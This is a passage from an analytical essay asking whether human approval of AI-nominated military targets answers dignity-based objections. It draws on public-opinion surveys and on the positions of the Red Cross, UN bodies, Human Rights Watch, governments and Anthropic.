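Opinion research can show whether people see contempt in these technologies, although on Anderson and Pildes's view the majority may be wrong about this. Campaigners often claim that the weapons dehumanize their targets and so make killing easier to support. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, says nobody had tested this claim. He distinguishes animalistic dehumanization, which likens people to animals and works through disgust, from mechanistic dehumanization,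 which treats them as things or data and works through "cold indifference". Dehumanization by scoring software would be mechanistic.

Lushenko and his co-authors designed an experiment for representative samples of Americans and Israelis. It varies whether the target of a drone strike is presented in words or pictures, and whether an operator or a machine has the authority to attack. The article gives the design and some predictions, but no results. Lushenko expected mechanistic dehumanization through images to affect support more than animalistic dehumanization through words.

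Earlier experiments by Lushenko's team found that changing a target's skin colour, location, sex or gender role did not raise Americans' support for drone strikes. Support was highest in the control groups, where the researchers did not vary these details. Lushenko takes this to suggest that how much people know about a target affects their attitudes. If he is right, a list of scores would make killing easier to support by leaving out so much about each target.

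Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about military AI more directly. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives the average ratings for that statement and two of the six uses.

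| Country | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
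| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

In every country people were more comfortable with AI that finds targets than with AI that attacks without a human, which is roughly the distinction behind the human-approval claim. But only the British average for the autonomous system fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale. People who strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were still, on average, fairly accepting of a machine that does. A general belief that AI benefits society predicted support for military AI far better than principled opposition to lethal autonomy did. That opposition made a clear difference only to people's views of the fully autonomous system.

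These averages probably overstate support a little, because people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to skip all six questions or answer "cannot assess". In France, 28.5% chose "cannot assess" for all six. The question about air strikes also left out everything that might express contempt, including whether the targets were people or buildings, any error rate, and any number of permitted deaths.

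In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told some participants in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about targeting risks such as misidentification. Their responses to this information were similar in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Opinion divides more over civilian deaths. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept unintended civilian deaths, whether the war involved real adversaries, partners or invented nations.

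None of these studies surveyed people whom an army was scoring as possible targets. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey anyone in an active war zone, and Lushenko's samples come from two countries that carry out such strikes. The surveys can therefore show how the practice looks to onlookers and to the side that uses it.

An army's own conduct is better evidence. People can compare the care it takes over its own citizens with the care it takes over others, or ask whether its software ever removes a name, without sharing its customs. Some features will remain open to dispute. Scoring a whole population, for example, fits both a policy of sparing civilians and a policy of finding as many targets as possible. A flat allowance of deaths, applied without weighing each case, has no comparable innocent interpretation.

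### Contempt without illegality

A lawyer could accept all this and still find the talk of contempt unnecessary. An army that adopts a list without checking it may be breaking the duty to verify targets, and one that never weighs civilian deaths is breaking the rule against excessive harm. An army that obeyed the law would also avoid most of the contempt.

Anderson and Pildes discuss a case in which a lawful result would not excuse a contemptuous reason. In 1970, Richmond, Virginia, was 52% Black. The city then annexed surrounding land, which cut that share to 42%, and later changed its elections so that Black voters could still win seats in proportion to their numbers. In *City of Richmond v. United States* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the result was lawful, but that the annexation would be invalid if the city had made it in order to discriminate, whatever its actual effect.

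Something similar could happen in war. Suppose two armies each carry out a hundred strikes and kill the same number of civilians, and a court would find every strike proportionate. One army weighed the deaths each time, while the other only checked that the number was under the limit. The families have lost as much in either case, but those whose relatives were killed by the second army could reasonably resent that it gave the deaths no weight. The comparison with Richmond is not exact, because a city owes its own citizens equal concern and an army does not owe that to the other side. The families can still expect the army to count their relatives' deaths for something.

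This reply does not help much outside such cases. Over many strikes the second army would almost certainly kill more people than the first, and the extra deaths would matter more than the insult. The expressive complaint is most distinct from the legal one when an army scores a whole population but attacks few of its members. It is also weakest then, because people can reasonably disagree about what the scoring means. Elias gains little from the expressive complaint, because the army targets him for fighting. If its rules express contempt, his neighbours have the best claim to resent it.

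## What do the Red Cross, UN human rights bodies and governments say?

Official bodies also appeal to dignity, mostly when they argue against autonomous weapons. A ban on those weapons would not cover an army that kills people like Elias with ordinary bombs. But the reasons for a ban may still apply to that army, so it matters both which systems an official document covers and why its drafters object to them.

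### The Red Cross on weapons that attack people

The ICRC (2021) asked states to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons. It wants the treaty to ban those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under limits, such as using them only against targets like warships and only where there are no civilians.

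The proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to attack people is based partly on law. Civilians can take part in fighting, and fighters can surrender or react to a wound, in so many ways that a target profile cannot capture who is protected. A person's protection can also change after a commander has launched the weapon.

The ICRC's other ground is ethical and relies on dignity. The ICRC argues that human agency requires "effective human deliberation", and that without it nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the people targeted. It also argues that people, unlike machines, may decide not to use force even when it would be lawful, and it objects to reducing human life to "sensor data and machine processing". These arguments contain four of the five demands: recognition, considered judgment, the ability to refrain, and no reduction to a profile.

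None of the four depends on whether the weapon fires itself. The officer who approved Elias in twenty seconds did not deliberate effectively, and all she had on him was processed data. But the ICRC was writing about autonomous weapons, which it distinguishes by whether a person chooses the specific target, and it is unclear how that test applies to Elias. The user of an autonomous weapon neither chooses nor knows whom it will hit, whereas the officer knew because his name was on her screen. But it is doubtful that accepting a name from a list counts as choosing it.

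An earlier ICRC paper, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), has wording that fits her better. It sets out the argument that dignity suffers if the decision to kill has "effectively, and functionally" passed to machines. By that standard, a signature doesn't settle how the decision was really made. But the paper presents this as an argument that people make, and it too is about autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* calls human agency in decisions to use force necessary to uphold dignity, but that passage is also about autonomous weapons.

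The ICRC's most detailed recent paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), doesn't help with targets nominated by an AI system because it expressly excludes decision-support systems. It also excludes ethical concerns, which it says states must address in addition to the law. On its website, the ICRC introduces the paper by saying, again about autonomous weapons, that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes users' moral agency and "the human dignity of those against whom force is used".

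### The Red Cross on software that advises

The main text on decision support is the ICRC's April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, which contains its warning about a "human rubber stamp". An annex lists sixteen preliminary recommendations. The guiding recommendation is that armies must keep human control and judgment over any choice that could endanger the "life, liberty, and dignity" of people caught up in a war. Here the ICRC does apply the word "dignity" to software that only recommends.

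It does not explain how such software endangers dignity, and the detailed recommendations are mostly about complying with the law. Several would change what happened to Elias:

- Users must check the software's output against all other information reasonably available, and must not make it the sole basis for a legal assessment.
- Designers should let users challenge an output and see how the system weighted its data and how old the data are.
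- Armies should consider "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down to leave time for thought.
- Before deciding how to use a system, an army should ask whether it should use one for that task at all.
- Recommendations must not feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

The officer who checked only that Elias's photograph showed a man breaks the rule about other sources. If Yuval Abraham's sources are right, the reviewers who listened for a male voice broke it too. The rule about feeding recommendations into weapons would forbid the army from letting the alert from Elias's phone release the bomb.

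An officer could follow all of these recommendations and still not meet every demand of the dignity objection. Suppose she compares Elias's score with the patrol's report, concludes that he lays mines and approves the strike. She has assessed the evidence for herself, which meets much of the demand for recognition and considered judgment. But the 2021 position also counted the possibility of restraint among the things machines would remove from killing. The advice on software protects the time in which she could show restraint, but it does not require her to consider sparing Elias, or require anyone to look at the house again before the bomb falls.

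The ICRC asks for more when an army detains someone. It writes that decisions on whether to hold a person and for how long involve humanitarian considerations, such as age, health and other individual circumstances, and that only human authorities can properly make these decisions. It also wants detaining authorities to keep direct contact with their prisoners. An army would therefore look more closely at a man's circumstances when it captures him than when it bombs him. Part of the reason is practical, since the army can see and question a prisoner. The law also lets armies kill fighters because of their status, but an army that has had a man's name for seven hours could find out his age.

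In its submission, the ICRC says that careful use of AI may help armies analyse information faster and more fully, and it suggests building tools that track where civilians are. On its website, it says that AI should support human decisions and not "impair or replace" them. So for the ICRC, a human's approval counts only if that person has done some of the judging.

### UN experts and the right to life

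Christof Heyns's 2013 report for the UN Human Rights Council was about "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for autonomous weapons. He recommended that states suspend work on aspects of them and that a high-level panel advise on an international policy. One of his reasons was that "robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings". JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) also quotes his statement that "Machines lack morality and mortality".

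Heyns also considered weapons with a human supervisor who can override them. He warned that this power may be of little use if the machine decides too fast, or if the supervisor cannot access the information behind its decision. In that case, he argued, the human is in practice out of the loop and the weapon is in effect autonomous. He was describing someone supervising a robot, but his point about information also applies to an officer who sees only a score, however much time she has. Although the report is about autonomous weapons, this argument is therefore also a direct objection to nominal human approval.

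The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, addressed the subject in 2018 in *General comment No. 36*, which interprets the treaty's article on the right to life. The Committee was troubled by autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" and concluded that states should not develop or use them unless their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. This conditional objection covers only autonomous weapons.

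Under a broader duty at the start of the same paragraph, states that study, develop or adopt weapons, or "means or methods of warfare", must always consider the effect on the right to life. The ICRC's submission treats AI that influences how an army uses its weapons as part of a method of warfare. If that is right, a state must consider how scoring software affects the right to life before adopting it. This duty alone would not require the state to put compassion back into the process.

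In *Killed by Robot or Human* (2025), Petra Perišić, a law professor at the University of Rijeka, explains why the right to life is of limited use here. Human rights law still applies in war, but the law of war determines which killings count as arbitrary. Outside war, a state may kill someone only because of what he is doing, for instance in self-defence, whereas in war it may kill someone because he is a fighter. So if the strike on Elias complies with the law of war, it is hard to call it arbitrary merely because software found him. A human rights lawyer who still thinks it wrong has to rely on dignity as a separate ground.

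In April 2024, soon after Abraham's article, a group of independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council condemned the reported use in Gaza of the decision-support systems Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?". They said that, if the reports were true, these systems together with reduced human diligence helped explain the number of deaths and destroyed homes. They were criticizing weak human review mainly for its consequences, so their criticism would not apply to a careless approval that happened to kill the right man alone in his house.

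In 2022 the Council asked its advisory committee to study a broad subject, the human rights implications of new technologies in the military domain. Heyns had urged the Council in 2016 to stay involved with both armed drones and autonomous weapons, because he saw each as a step in the depersonalisation of force. He noted that other UN bodies do not deal with policing in the same way, so people would be left unprotected in that area if the Council withdrew.

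### The Secretary-General and the Geneva talks

The UN largely handles autonomous weapons separately from other military AI, and the strongest moral language is about autonomous weapons. Perišić records that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, has called the prospect of machines with the power to take human lives "morally repugnant". In August 2026 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned in a joint appeal published by the ICRC that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

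Read literally, those words could describe Lavender, which reportedly picked out people by itself, but Guterres and Spoljaric's appeal calls for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems and discusses no other weapon systems. They named the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, as the clearest path to negotiations. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under that treaty since 2016, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that states would meet in Geneva the week after the appeal.

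The experts' working definition, as quoted on Opinio Juris, covers weapons able to find, choose and attack a target with no "intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. The quoted sentence leaves open how much an operator must do to count as intervening. An army could argue that spending twenty seconds approving a nominated target is enough, and that its system is therefore not an autonomous weapon. A treaty built on this definition would give armies a reason to add an approval step, but would need further rules to make that step meaningful.

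In December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI in general. The resulting 2025 UN report includes replies from the ICRC, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and civil society groups. The Assembly then arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. This track does include decision support, which the Secretary-General described in an earlier report as one of the most widespread military uses of AI. The ICRC's sentence about life, liberty and dignity entered the UN's discussion through this track, as the view of one contributor.

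For the June exchanges, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that such systems work at a speed and scale within their users' cognitive capacities and that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". It also argues that an army that chose a fast method cannot use the resulting shortage of time as an excuse for poor checks.

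It develops the dignity argument much more fully for autonomous weapons than for decision support. In a 2025 report quoted by Common Dreams, it wrote that the dignity critique is "not focused on the systems generating the wrong outcomes" and would hold even for weapons that made no errors. Its 2026 briefing on decision support lists dignity among the rights at stake and says that many of its concerns about autonomous weapons also apply there, but most of the text is about complying with the law. Other rights groups go further. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* describes a statement whose signatories say that armies should not use AI even to recommend people as targets, partly because it makes decisions look more objective than they are. On that view, better human review would not solve the problem.

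### Humanity as a legal principle

Lawyers who want to extend the dignity objection to decision support usually start from the principle of humanity. Since 1899, treaties on war have included the Martens Clause, under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule covers their case.

Lawyers disagree about how much the principle of humanity adds. Some regard it as the foundation of the whole law of war, so that anyone interpreting an unclear rule should choose the reading that best protects the person. Others think it inspired the rules but has little force outside them. The difference would matter to Elias because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and "feasible" is vague. On the stronger view, a reviewer with hours available should use some of them to learn about him, while on the weaker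 view she only has to be reasonably sure of his status.

Military manuals tend to interpret the principle of humanity narrowly. Australian guidance equates it with the ban on unnecessary suffering, and an American manual on insurgencies treats it as a ban on gratuitous violence. Both bans concern the injury a weapon causes and whether it serves a purpose. The bomb that kills Elias violates neither, whoever or whatever chose him. A government that reads the principle this way doesn't need the human-approval claim, since on its view nothing about the choice of target could violate the principle.

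Lawyers who apply the stronger reading to decision support describe two losses of dignity. The person targeted is reduced to data, and the operator merely approves the system's output and no longer exercises moral choice. Perišić reports that Heyns had made the second point about people who use autonomous weapons. This point is useful in practice because soldiers can raise it themselves, though it is odd to complain on an officer's behalf when someone else dies. An officer can object that her orders make her responsible for deaths without giving her any means of judging them, and armies listen to their own officers more readily than to the people they attack.

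Perišić also reports the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's view that civilians are the only serious candidates for having their dignity violated, since soldiers know what to expect and can usually opt out. Many conscripts can't opt out, and Perišić answers that if dignity is the inherent worth of every human being, nobody forfeits it by fighting. She then asks whether "meaningful human control" could settle the dispute over autonomous weapons. That is close to the claim that human approval answers the dignity objection, with the important difference that the control must be meaningful.

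### What governments promise

The best-known government formula comes from the US Defense Department, whose directive on autonomy in weapons has required since 2012 that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. American officials say "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

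The directive's formula does not require anyone to exercise judgment about the particular person attacked. A commander who studies a scoring system's error rate and decides to trust its lists has exercised human judgment over the use of force, and he may sincerely think the level appropriate. The ordinary bomb that killed Elias would raise no difficulty under the directive, because a pilot dropped it on a location that people had given him.

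Allied governments use similar language for military AI as a whole. NATO's 2021 strategy calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and clear human responsibility. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 61 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" whose principles include appropriate human involvement, while around thirty others there did not. These commitments are not limited to weapons, so they cover nomination software, which the proposed treaty would not, but they are also vaguer than the treaty. Human Rights Watch complains that talk of "responsibility" risks obscuring states' existing legal duties. Responsibility also differs from recognition, because a state can make an officer answerable for Elias's death without giving her any reason for it.

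According to the ICRC, many states have raised the ethical concerns it set out in 2021, but they raised them about autonomous weapons. Other states consider national measures sufficient. States that share the ICRC's concerns need to explain why those concerns should end once a human approves a name. They cannot answer that the human always matters, because governments also treat human approval as adjustable. According to Human Rights Watch, the British army tested a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 to cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours or days to minutes. A human reportedly remains in the loop for now, but officials have reportedly not ruled out more autonomy later.

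### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the American military use its language models for fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the Defense Department. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. This objection is about error, so a more reliable model would answer it.

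The work that Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven during the war in Iran was permitted as long as people made the final decisions, which is the same condition as in the human-approval claim.

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, criticises the line in her post on Opinio Juris. She grants that it may have ethical value, but thinks it suggests that the presence of a human is the main safeguard. She distinguishes control, the power to step in, from judgment, working out from the circumstances whether an attack is lawful. She argues that autonomous weapons weaken judgment because people judge attacks in advance and in general terms. With decision support, the software selects and correlates the features it identifies as relevant, then gives the operator a target ready to attack without the context needed to assess what the data mean, so the operator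 keeps control but loses judgment.

Villar also argues that people accept an army's conduct as legitimate if they believe it takes care to spare civilians, and that seeing a human approve each target encourages that belief. If the human cannot assess the target, she argues, the legitimacy is an illusion. She does not ask for a ban, and accepts software that gathers and presents information as long as the operator decides who is a lawful target.

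Villar's account of judgment is persuasive for the officer who has only a score, but it is too broad as a claim about nomination by software. The officer with the patrol's report also got Elias's name from the software, and she had the context she needed. The problem is what information reaches the reviewer. Villar also describes the use of decision support as an attempt to win legitimacy for controversial systems, but she offers no evidence of what armies intended, and speed is an obvious other motive. Decision support can have the effect she describes even without that intent, because a company, an army and a worried public can all honestly take the human's presence as reassurance.

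Anthropic's line still has some merit. It is fairly clear whether a weapon fires without a human, and a supplier could write that limit into a contract. It is much harder for a company to know how carefully officers review names, particularly inside classified systems. But a supplier could ask for more than a human in the loop without watching every officer, for example by requiring that reviewers see the evidence behind a name and that the army keep records of refusals. Human Rights Watch argues that companies should take heightened care when they sell to parties at war, because they share a responsibility not to contribute to abuses.

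### Where each body stands on approval

The table shows what each body's moral argument applies to, and how each body regards human approval given without a real check.

| Body | Main target of its moral argument | A bare approval of an AI-nominated target |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Autonomous weapons; briefly, decision support | Not enough |
| Heyns, for the UN Human Rights Council | Autonomous weapons | Not enough, by the logic of his point about supervisors |
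| UN Human Rights Committee | Autonomous weapons | Not addressed in its passage on compassion |
| Guterres and Spoljaric, joint appeal | Autonomous weapons | Not addressed |
| Human Rights Watch | Autonomous weapons; briefly, decision support | Not enough |
| US Defense Department | No dignity argument in its formula | Enough, if commanders judge the level appropriate |

The United States comes closest to accepting that human approval answers the dignity objection, although its formula is a rule for designing weapons and was not written to address dignity. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decisions is similar. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch reject the claim that human approval is enough by itself, mainly because a person who only confirms a target cannot do what the law requires. Neither has said that careful approval would fail. The ICRC is therefore committed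 to the view that approval respects the person targeted if someone has really deliberated about him.

Documents that cover only autonomous weapons are not evidence for or against an army's practice of having people decide whether to fire at targets an AI system picked. The army cannot show that this practice is acceptable by pointing out that no body has condemned it, because the documents do not address it. Campaigners also misuse the documents when they quote the ICRC's words on dignity and machines as if they were about Lavender. They would do better to quote the ICRC's reason, that without effective deliberation nobody has recognised the dignity of the person killed, and then ask the army to show who deliberated about Elias.
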